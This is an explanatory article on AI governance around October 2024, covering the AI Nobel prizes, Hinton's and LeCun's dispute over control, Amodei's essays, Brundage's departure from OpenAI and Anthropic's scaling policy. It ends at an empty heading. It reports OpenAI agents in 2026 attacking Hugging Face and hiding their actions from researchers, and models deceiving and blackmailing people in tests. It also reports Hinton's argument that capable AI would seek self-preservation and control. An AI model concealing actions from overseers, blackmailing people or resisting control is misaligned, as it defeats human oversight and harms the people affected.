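# AI governance in October 2024: the Nobel prizes for AI research and the US National Security Memorandum

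## The Nobel prizes of 8 and 9 October and Geoffrey Hinton's warnings

In October 2024 two Nobel prizes went to research on artificial intelligence (AI). That month, one of the leading AI companies also rewrote its safety rules, and the US president signed a national security memorandum on AI. The three companies that matter most here all build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models near the best performance of their time. OpenAI, in San Francisco, makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London.

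At the start of October 2024, very little binding US law applied to advanced AI models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Days later the administration announced an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute had no power to compel developers, so it tested models with their consent. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before release.

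Beyond that, the government relied on promises. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, told the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models for dangers before releasing them. Sixteen companies made similar commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models costing over $100 million to train to write safety plans and follow them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used.

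### The physics prize

On 8 October John Hopfield of Princeton University and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto shared the physics prize equally. In *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cited them for work that laid the basis for machines to learn by means of artificial neural networks. An artificial neural network is a collection of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, or weights. Its makers get it to do a task by adjusting the weights, not by writing rules.

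Hopfield's network, from 1982, is a memory that recovers a whole item from a piece of it. *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*, an essay on the award, quotes Hopfield's own example: the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" ought to bring back the full reference to a physics paper. The mathematics is short, and the Nobel committee set it out in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024). Each unit sᵢ is either 0 (off) or 1 (on). A weight wᵢⱼ joins each pair of units and is the same in both directions. The network as a whole has an energy:

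E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ, summed over all pairs.

The network updates one randomly chosen unit at a time. The sum of that unit's weights to the units that are on is hᵢ. If hᵢ is above zero, the unit is set to 1, otherwise to 0. Switching a unit on changes the energy by −hᵢ and switching it off changes it by +hᵢ, so no update raises the energy. The network's memories are the states it settles into, where no single update changes anything.

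A network of four units can store the pattern 1, 1, 1, 0. The storage rule goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that neurons active together strengthen their link. Each pair of units that agrees in the pattern gets a weight of +1, and each pair that differs gets −1. The weights among the first three units are then +1, the fourth unit's weights are all −1, and the stored pattern has energy −3. Damaging the pattern to 1, 1, 0, 0 raises the energy to −1. When the third unit updates, it receives 1 + 1 = 2 and switches on, which restores the pattern and lowers the energy to −3. The other units do not change, whatever the order of updates. The network also recovers the pattern from 1, 1, 1, 1, because the fourth unit receives −3 and switches off. But a fragment can be too small to recover the pattern from, as with 0, 0, 0, 0, where every sum is zero and no unit changes.

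To store several patterns, the network adds the weights that each would need. If it stores too many, the memories interfere with one another. Physicists later used the theory of spin glasses (disordered magnets) to calculate the limit, which is about 0.14 random patterns per unit.

Between 1983 and 1985 Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and other colleagues turned this into a machine that deals in probabilities. In a Boltzmann machine each state s of the network has the probability

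P(s) ∝ e^(−E/T),

where T plays the part of temperature and E has an extra term for each unit's own bias towards being on. In the four-unit example, with no biases and T = 1, the stored pattern is e² or about 7.4 times as likely as the damaged one. At a higher T the gap narrows. The purpose is also different. A Hopfield network gives back a particular pattern, whereas a Boltzmann machine learns the statistics of its training examples and can produce new ones like them. "Visible" units hold the data and "hidden" units pick up regularities behind it. Europhysics News gives the case of a machine that learns pictures of landscapes and faces: its states fall into two clusters, one for each category.

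The learning rule compares two averages:

Δwᵢⱼ ∝ ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩data − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩model.

The data average is how often units i and j are on together while the training examples fix the visible units. The model average is how often they are on together when the network runs freely. The weight between them goes up if the data average is higher than the model average and down if it is lower. The rule is elegant but slow, because every step needs long simulations for both averages. The full Boltzmann machine found little practical use at first.

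Today's networks learn by a different method, backpropagation. The training program measures the error in the network's output, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 that this lets networks with hidden layers do tasks that are impossible without hidden layers. Others had found the calculation earlier, for related problems. Boltzmann machines returned in the 2000s in a simpler form, with connections only between visible and hidden units. Hinton found a fast approximate way to train these in 2002. In 2006 he, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh used them to prepare deep networks one layer at a time before training the networks with backpropagation. Researchers later found ways to do without this preparation. In *The Godfather of AI*, the reporter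 Metz (2024) asked Hinton whether the Boltzmann machine had been a dead end. Hinton compared it to an enzyme, which gets a reaction over a barrier and is absent from the final product.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder thought the prizewinning work was not physics. BetaKit's *‘AI godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton co-wins 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024) quotes her describing the laureates as computer scientists and the award as a sign that physics is in crisis. She added that the committee had ignored neural networks until everyone was using ChatGPT. But Graham Taylor, a former student of Hinton's, pointed out in Physics Today's *Leaders in artificial neural network development share 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024) that these networks settle into low-energy states "much like physical systems do". The committee drew a more exact parallel, noting that the sum hᵢ has the same form as Pierre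 Weiss's formula for how atomic magnets line up in a solid.

That case seems sound for the two networks in the citation, whose equations come from the physics of magnets and gases, but it is much weaker for ChatGPT. Hinton told Metz that backpropagation "has less to do with physics" and that a Nobel prize for computer science, if one existed, would have suited the work better.

### The chemistry prize

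The chemistry prize, announced a day later, was for research on proteins. David Baker of the University of Washington received half for designing proteins that don't exist in nature. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague John Jumper shared the other half for predicting the shapes of natural proteins.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Determining the shape by experiment can take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicts the positions of the protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. It also uses databases of related sequences from other organisms and, where they exist, known structures of similar proteins. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together across many species, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold2 also gives a confidence score for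 each amino acid in the predicted structure.

AlphaFold2 became well known through CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest in which entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Jumper and colleagues reported the result in *Nature* in 2021. AlphaFold2's median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, against 2.8 for the next best method. Its median score was 92.4 on the contest's 100-point scale, and the organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to experimental results. The day before the chemistry announcement, the physics committee called AlphaFold the "most spectacular scientific breakthrough" from deep learning so far.

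### What the laureates warned of

Hinton had left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI, and he returned to the subject immediately after winning the prize. Physics World's *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics* (2024) reports that he distinguished guilt over doing something a person knew to be wrong from regret over something they would do again in the same circumstances but which might turn out badly. His regret was of the second kind, because his work might lead to "systems more intelligent than us that eventually take control".

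His fullest statement that day came in a telephone call with the Nobel Prize website, transcribed in *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). He argued that everybody knows what to do about climate change and the obstacle is political will, whereas nobody has a recipe for dealing with AI. He thought people had "the next few years" to find out whether there was any way to deal with the threat of losing control. When the interviewer brought up Asilomar, the meeting at which biologists agreed on safeguards for genetic engineering, Hinton called it a good model but expected AI to be harder because it has many more practical uses than cloning.

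Sandbox Labs AI's *Forging the Future* (2024) reports Hinton as saying that top researchers he knew expected AI to become more intelligent than people within the next 20 years. He told *The New York Times* in 2023 that he used to think this was 30 to 50 years away or more, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ wins Nobel Prize for work he fears threatens humanity*. Coates's *Geoffrey Hinton warns of AI’s growing danger after Nobel Prize win* (2024) lists cyber-attacks, fake videos and political interference among Hinton's more immediate worries. In December, according to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner*, he added autonomous weapons and predicted that nobody would regulate them.

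The University of Toronto's *In his words* (2024) reports a press conference at which Hinton said he wanted many of the best young researchers to work on AI safety and governments to make large companies supply the computing power. He named OpenAI as a company that shouldn't be able to leave safety research "on the back burner". He also said he was proud that one of his students had fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The student was Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the board's short-lived removal of Altman in 2023 and had since left the company.

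In this form, Hinton's argument is modest. People have no experience with machines smarter than themselves, so they need to study how to control them. That is a decent reason to fund research. The argument leaves open how control would be lost and how likely that is, and Hinton didn't claim to know in those interviews.

Hopfield reached a similar conclusion through a different argument, drawn from physics. Speaking to a gathering at Princeton, he said he found it "very unnerving" that nobody understands modern AI systems well enough to know their limits. According to Fox 41 Yakima's *Nobel-winning physicist ‘unnerved’ by AI technology he helped create*, he argued that large collections of interacting parts have collective properties that the individual parts don't show, so a designer can't be sure whether "some spontaneous but unwanted thing is lying hidden in the works". He compared this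 with ice-nine, the crystal in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that soldiers wanted for solidifying mud but that freezes the oceans.

Hassabis had already warned publicly about AI's risks. In May 2023 he and Hinton signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2023 he told *The Guardian* that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change, and suggested an international scientific panel like the one on climate. Unlike either physics laureate, he was running one of the laboratories that build the technology at the time.

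### Yann LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Three days after the physics prize, *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview in which he called the idea that AI would soon threaten humanity "complete B.S."

In the long extracts in Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, LeCun argued that a house cat has a mental model of the physical world, a persistent memory, some ability to reason and an ability to plan. He said the frontier models of 2024 had none of these. They predicted the next word, and their enormous memories let them seem to reason while they repeated their training data. He thought people are easily fooled because they mistake fluency for intelligence. TechSpot quotes him saying that "you can manipulate language and not be smart". In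 his view, human-level AI could take decades and would need machines that learn about the world as a baby animal does, for instance from video.

Hinton and LeCun contradict each other on language models. Hinton hoped the prize would make him more credible "when I say these things really do understand what they're saying". Their timelines are closer than they sound, since "decades" and "the next 20 years" overlap. LeCun also thought machines could match people, and he was trying to build ones that would. A week after the interview he lectured at Columbia University on how to get there with systems that are "steerable and safe", a phrase from the lecture's title as given in *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024).

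Hinton and LeCun disagree mainly about control. Even if LeCun is right about everything in the cat argument, a different sort of machine, with a model of the world and the ability to plan, will eventually arrive, and someone will have to make it do what people want. Hinton told the podcaster Steven Bartlett in 2025, in a conversation that The Singju Post transcribed, that LeCun expects people to build these machines to be obedient. Hinton thinks nobody knows how to do that.

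LeCun had a point about the order of work. He had written in May 2024 that before urgently working out how to control such systems, researchers needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for one smarter than a cat. Engineering safeguards for a machine that nobody can describe is hard. But waiting carries little risk only if the design is slow to arrive and safeguards can be developed quickly, and he gave no strong reason to expect either. Bengio replied that he hoped LeCun was right, but wanted governments involved anyway instead of trusting to competition and the profit motive.

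Later events count against the cat argument. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had been instructed to find a way to exploit a software flaw. According to Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Hinton noted that the agents worked out how to collaborate and then hid what they had done from the researchers. This required planning, even if the agents lack other abilities. The attack is weaker evidence against LeCun's view of obedience, because he was talking about machines of a different design, but it does show that developers in 2026 could not count on their existing machines to obey.

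### What the prize does and doesn't certify

The Academy honoured inventions from the 1980s and the work that grew out of them. Hinton told BetaKit that the committee had also recognised his advocacy for AI safety, but the citation does not mention it. The committee's chair, Ellen Moons, did tell reporters that people are responsible for using the technology safely and ethically, according to the Inquirer. The committee's scientific background document ends by stating that the future depends on how humans choose to use these "incredibly potent tools". That remark concerns misuse, whereas Hinton's main fear is that AI will escape human control.

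Hinton's expertise in neural networks carries over to questions of AI risk to some extent. He has spent decades studying how networks acquire their abilities, so his statement that no one knows how to guarantee what a very capable one will do deserves weight. His expertise is less useful for predicting dates or judging politics and economics. His record as a forecaster is mixed. He was right about neural networks when most of the field told him they would never work. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would probably outdo them within five years, but hospitals still needed radiologists long after that. He now thinks he expected smarter-than-human AI too late.

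Hinton and LeCun share the same Turing Award, so honours can't settle their argument, but the Nobel gave Hinton a larger audience. Within two days, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, congratulated the laureates and pointed out that Hinton and Hopfield continue to warn the public (Aguirre, 2024, *FLI Statement on Nobel Prize Winners*). Hinton had hoped for this kind of attention, and told Metz that the prize could mean people would take him more seriously.

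### Hinton in 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, Hinton gave a rough estimate of 10% to 20% for the chance that AI wipes out humanity within about three decades. He told Bartlett that it is extreme to put the risk below 1%, and also extreme to be confident, as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky is, that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He said the probabilities in between are very hard to estimate.

For a while, Hinton looked for a remedy in how AI is built. In August 2025, he urged companies to give AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He reasoned that a mother and her baby are the one familiar case of a more intelligent being letting a less intelligent one direct it. Nobody has shown how to train such an instinct into a model.

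By September 2026 Hinton had a fuller account of how things could go wrong and a shorter deadline. After a closed briefing for US senators, he told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to act. He explained his reasoning to *The Atlantic*, in an interview that Ma summarises. A moderately intelligent AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide because they wanted a better world to live in. Hinton still worries about the smarter AI, because understanding what people meant doesn't make it care, and an AI with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and take control in order to achieve it. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he made the same point at a lecture in Toronto in November, where he called "being intelligent and wanting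 what we want" two very different things.

He also wanted stricter measures than in 2024, when he had called for companies to do more research. Now he wanted them to prove their products safe to someone else before release, much as drug makers must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration. *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), an account on the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网) of his 6 October interview with the podcaster Nayeema Raza, describes this as moving the burden of proof from society to the developer. He gave regulators one or two years to catch up. He also said that AI development will not stop and that he uses AI himself. He said GPT had taken an algorithm he thought of 30 years ago and designed and run the experiments in minutes, work that used to take a week.

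The best-known attack on him that autumn came from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said that all Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that the 10% to 20% figure was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied in *The Guardian* on 13 October that he wasn't predicting anything specific, but that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the exchange. Huang is right that the figure isn't based on a model or a body of data, but Hinton's argument requires only that the risk isn't tiny. The argument does leave out the benefits people would lose by forgoing AI, which Hinton himself considers large, since he expects great gains in health care. On the same day, he and Bengio signed an open letter with about 400 other scientists. They want a global organisation that would set rules for containing AI models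 with hacking abilities and log every escape.

It is less clear how far Hinton wants to slow AI down. He described regulation to *The Atlantic* as a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. But Kennedy, who spoke to him in November, places him firmly among those who want to slow development (*‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, 2026). Kennedy also found him unconvinced by Anthropic's case for pressing on in case China gets there first. Hinton thought AI was close to being able to develop its own successors without human help. Asked whether it might exterminate mankind, he said there was "a significant chance of that". He added that people could still do many things to prevent it, but were putting nowhere near enough effort into finding out how to share the planet with a superintelligent AI.

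## Two accounts from inside the AI companies: Dario Amodei's essay and Miles Brundage's resignation

That October, two people inside leading AI companies also published long accounts of where the technology was heading. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described what AI could do for people if everything went well. Miles Brundage explained why he was leaving OpenAI, where he advised the executives and board on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

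### Amodei's reasons and his definition

Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* on Friday 11 October 2024, two days after the chemistry prize, and dedicated it to the winners. He explained that he usually wrote about risks because they depended on what people did about them, while market forces would bring many of AI's benefits anyway. He also thought that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise their own technology. But he had decided that fear wasn't enough to motivate people and that they needed some picture of a good outcome.

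Amodei had reason to worry about sounding like a propagandist. The Verge's *Anthropic’s CEO thinks AI will lead to a utopia* (2024) discussed the essay alongside reports that Anthropic hoped to raise money at a valuation of $40 billion. The article also wrongly lists mind uploading among the things he envisioned. He thought uploading was possible in principle but expected it to come after the period his essay covers.

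Amodei avoids the term AGI, which he finds vague and overhyped, and writes about "powerful AI" instead. He means a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or take much longer. His predictions cover the five to ten years after it arrives.

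### From ten times the discoveries to a century of biology

Amodei draws on economics to argue that the more intelligence there is, the more progress depends on whatever else is scarce. An air force, for example, needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots doesn't help much if it has run out of planes. He rejects both the idea that superior intelligence will solve everything within days and the idea that the world changes so slowly that extra intelligence will add very little.

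He names five limits. Experiments take time, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and one experiment often builds on another. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few measurements to choose between their many ideas. Some systems are so chaotic that even a brilliant forecaster can predict them only slightly further ahead than an ordinary one. Human institutions impose constraints, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials. Physical laws are the only absolute limit. Intelligence can gradually find ways around the other four, perhaps by inventing a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment.

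Amodei thinks that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. It is usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He argues that these discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. CRISPR was known in bacteria from the 1980s, he writes, but it took another 25 years for people to realise that it could edit genes. Successful projects were often small and unpromising at first, so money wasn't the main constraint. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could work at once. Powerful AI would supply the missing talent by designing and directing experiments as a senior biologist does, as well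 as analysing the data.

At ten times the speed, five years would bring 50 years of progress and ten years would bring 100. Amodei doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. Clinical trials are an obvious obstacle, but he blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, which need huge studies to show any effect. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. If a very effective drug takes about a year from start to finish, there is time for several attempts in five to ten years.

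The weak point is the step from major discoveries to progress as a whole. Suppose the discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half continues at its present pace. Overall progress then runs at

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times

its old speed, so ten years bring 55 years' worth and five years bring 27.5. To get a full century, Amodei needs almost everything else in medicine to follow from the discoveries, and to follow quickly. He says that it mostly does follow, but gives little evidence. CRISPR is also a less tidy example than he makes it. Biologists noticed the odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987 but didn't show until 2007 that they were part of an immune system. Some of the delay was laboratory work, though cleverer researchers might have started it sooner.

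If the speed-up happens, Amodei expects doctors to be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases. He thinks cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95% or more, and that the human lifespan could double to about 150 years. He warns that he did not use a rigorous method to make the list and that its details will almost certainly be wrong.

Amodei is less sure about poverty, because corruption and weak institutions hold economies back and intelligence can't easily fix them. He hopes that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He calls annual growth of 20% in the developing world a "dream scenario". He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy, since it also helps with propaganda and surveillance. On work, he expects people to find meaning without being the best at anything, but thinks AI will eventually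 be so cheap and capable that the present economic system stops making sense. He suggests a few possible replacements, including a universal basic income, without much confidence in any of them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #86* (2024), thought Amodei's essay was mostly good, and read it as describing a world that has already solved the problem of controlling AI and has years of relative normality to enjoy the results. Hinton warned that people might not solve that problem.

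### The entente and the "suicide race"

Since AI wouldn't favour democracy by itself, Amodei proposed that democracies should get it first. He called this the "entente strategy", after a forthcoming paper from the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its lead to gain military superiority and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it, much as the Atoms for Peace programme shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries joined, the coalition's opponents would eventually do better to stop competing and take the same deal. The National Security Memorandum of 24 October also made American leadership in AI a goal.

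Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, attacked the proposal that month. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) argues that if the United States races, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety to win. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides lose if either finishes. His argument depends on the premise that researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, and he challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for control.

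Tegmark wants countries to pursue "tool AI" such as AlphaFold instead, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. Under his proposal, governments would set safety standards for AI as they do for medicines and aircraft, and developers would have to show quantitatively that their systems meet them. Jet engines, for example, must have a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. No company could release an AGI without a comparable guarantee, and the riskiest systems would need one before development. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest, without needing to trust each other, and could then press other countries to follow.

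One reader objected that if tool AI means any AI that people can control, then the advice amounts to building AI safely, which everybody already wants. That seems right, although the proposal to make companies prove control before release is still substantive. Another reader thought that someone who fears permanent dictatorship much more than loss of control might still reasonably want to race. Tegmark answered that a machine nobody can control is no defence against dictators, and that the two sides could keep building controllable AI and deter each other as they do now. His answer is strong if loss of control is likely, but weaker if the risk is small.

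Amodei gave the best reply himself in a sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. He argues that stopping is untenable because other companies would build powerful AI nearly as fast if one stopped, and authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies did. He says nobody has a way to enforce an agreement with those countries, but denying them chips could slow them down by a few years, and the democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully. Laws and industry standards would restrain the companies racing one another at home.

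This partly answers Tegmark's objection, since it treats the lead as time for safety work. It is also a change from 2024, when Amodei wanted the coalition to scale quickly and didn't mention using the lead to slow down. Tegmark has no good answer to the problem of enforcement if China's leaders don't share his fears, and Amodei doesn't have one to the question of who will make the leading companies use their lead for safety work. He admits that US policymakers have largely rejected even the chip controls and modest regulation that Anthropic asked for.

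### What else the sequel changed

Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the sequel entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier views. He is right about the broad position, and Amodei repeats his definition of powerful AI almost word for word. But Amodei had changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, on several points.

In January 2026 Amodei thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away, and that there was a very strong chance it would come within a few years. One reason was that AI now wrote much of the code at Anthropic, which sped up the development of its own successors. In a 2024 footnote he had predicted that this process would have a smaller effect than people might imagine. In 2026 he worried that it could give the leading country an advantage that others would never make up.

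Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) listed massive job loss as the first warning. In 2024 Amodei had expected people to stay economically useful for a while by doing whatever AI couldn't, but now he bet "pretty strongly" against the labour market recovering as it had after farming became mechanised. He argued that AI was advancing faster than earlier technologies and covered so many kinds of thinking that workers would have few similar jobs to move to. He predicted that it could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

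He also became warier of the democracies he wanted to arm. He ranked them second, after the Chinese Communist Party, on his list of those who might use AI to seize or abuse power, and he ranked AI companies fourth. He wanted democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents, and he ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay more valuable for its remedies than its warnings. The remedies include progressive taxation to share the gains, and laws that make AI companies disclose more about the risks of their models.

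Amodei takes a middle position in the dispute between Hinton and LeCun. He attributes to LeCun the view that AI can't turn on people because nothing would give it the impulse to, and answers that models have already deceived and blackmailed people in tests. But he also rejects the argument that training will inevitably make AI seek power, which he thinks relies too much on theory and too little on experience of how models behave.

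### The forecasts in late 2026

By December 2026 the date in Amodei's first essay looked a little early, but much closer than sceptics had expected. His definition requires AI that can prove unsolved theorems. In January he wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI. Models came closer to his definition during the year. In July the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together, much as he had expected copies of an AI to, and by October AI was doing a week's experimental work for Hinton in minutes.

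AI didn't yet meet the whole definition. A country of geniuses would presumably be able to build its own successors without human help. In January Amodei thought AI might be only one or two years from doing that, and in November Hinton still described that ability as close.

The five to ten years Amodei allowed for biology have therefore barely begun, if they have begun at all, so it is too soon to judge his predictions about cancer or lifespan. By his own account, animal experiments can take months and human studies often take years, so the evidence will come slowly. He also noted that even if AI made it possible to double the human lifespan within that period, people might not know it yet.

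Faster thinking does not by itself shorten an experiment that has to wait for cells to grow. Amodei hoped that AI would invent quicker methods and run many projects at once, but it is not yet clear whether it will do so as fast as he expected.

### Why Brundage left OpenAI

Brundage had worked at OpenAI for more than six years, first as a policy researcher and finally as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. He announced his departure on 23 October 2024 in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*. He wanted to publish more freely, because OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its staff's work from so many angles, that he couldn't write about everything he thought important. He considered some limits reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's own, but he wrote that "the constraints have become too much". He also wanted to be less biased, and to be believed when he told policymakers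 to hurry, since people dismiss such warnings as hype when they come from the industry. He felt he had already told OpenAI's leaders most of what he thought they needed to do.

Brundage then wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world as a whole was not ready either. He made no exception for Anthropic, despite its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy of 15 October.

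The statement is less dramatic in context. Brundage used "ready for AGI" to mean able to "safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems", which is a continuing ability and doesn't depend on when a particular machine arrives. He didn't think OpenAI's leadership would find his verdict controversial. He also distinguished being ready in 2024 from being on track to be ready in time, which he thought depended on regulation, company culture and how hard safety turned out to be. Still, he thought the remaining gaps were large enough to occupy him for the rest of his career. His calm tone makes it easy to miss how odd it is that a company's leaders could broadly agree they weren't prepared for what they were trying to build.

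### Whether OpenAI was downgrading safety

The AGI Readiness team broke up as Brundage left. Its economic researchers, led by Pamela Mishkin, moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The others went to various teams, though Fortune noted on 24 October 2024 that Brundage didn't specify which ones. He also worked with Josh Achiam to transfer some projects to a new Mission Alignment team.

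Five months earlier, OpenAI had broken up its Superalignment team, which was supposed to work out within four years how to make AI safe once it was much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Fortune reported on 17 May that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage on policy, left at the end of November. She told colleagues that after he left and their team was disbanded, she couldn't see a place at OpenAI for her kind of work, which included testing for dangerous abilities and researching how to govern AI agents.

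Obsolete's *End of an Era* (2024) presents the case that OpenAI was losing interest in safety. Brundage resigned as the company was reportedly trying to become a for-profit business, and he had written in 2019 that its non-profit status was part of what attracted him. The Superalignment team never received the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had promised it. The newsletter suggests that Brundage may have kept his criticism mild to avoid discouraging other safety-minded people from joining, but allows that he may really have had few complaints.

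The first suggestion is hard to test as an account of Brundage's private motives, because it relies on reading his politeness as evidence of discontent. What he told colleagues is better evidence. He said that OpenAI needed people who cared about its mission and would speak up, and he encouraged others to work there. OpenAI offered him funding and early access to its models, and would have no right to review his work before publication. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence. OpenAI supported his decision to leave and thanked him in a statement to reporters.

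The case against OpenAI as a company is stronger. Campbell's message shows that at least some of the policy work no longer had a dedicated team, and Leike's complaint came from a different part of the company, which did technical research. The newsletter Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the Mission Alignment team too. These cases suggest that teams with a mandate to look beyond the next product didn't last long at OpenAI, though they don't prove that it spent less on safety overall. Moving people to other teams can also spread their expertise, and the economists seem to have gained a senior sponsor.

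Brundage criticized OpenAI more openly after he left. In March 2025 he accused the company of rewriting the history of its cautious release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019, and of asking for overwhelming evidence of danger before it would slow down. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to make independent auditing of frontier AI companies standard practice. The institute addresses a problem he raised in his resignation post. A company can't easily prove that its models are safe without revealing commercial secrets or information that others could misuse, and rivals who can't check one another's safety will assume the worst and cut corners. An auditor with access to confidential information could check a company's claims without publishing its secrets.

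### How soon, and who must be prepared

Amodei and Brundage both thought time was short. Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. Brundage was wary of treating AGI as a single event, but he expected that within a few years at most, dozens of companies would have systems capable of posing catastrophic risks. He had once argued that forecasting dates mattered little, since many of the right policies would be the same whatever the date. He changed his mind because he came to think most policymakers won't act until a problem looks urgent.

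Amodei and Brundage differed over who had to prepare. In 2024 Amodei thought it was mainly the democracies and their companies, which had to build powerful AI first. Brundage called the existing proposals to race especially bad. He thought a race would encourage companies and governments to neglect safety, and might raise the chance of an attack on Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. He expected Western countries to stay well ahead of China, but pointed out that autocracies had enough chips and know-how to build very sophisticated systems even while behind. If so, the democracies would still face danger from the countries that lost the race, and would have to cooperate with them on safety.

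## Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy of 15 October

On 15 October, eight days before Brundage wrote that no frontier lab was ready for AGI, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the voluntary rules it uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The first version came out in September 2023 and followed an idea from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, repeats the company's central promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it has measures in place to keep the risk acceptable.

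Those measures come in grades called AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards, which Anthropic based on laboratory biosafety levels. Each has security rules against theft of the model's weights and deployment rules against misuse. In October 2024 all of Anthropic's models were under ASL-2, whose security should stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 security should also stop criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not a government that singles out Anthropic. The company expected ASL-3 security to require the work of roughly 5–10% of its employees.

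### One model's path through the rules

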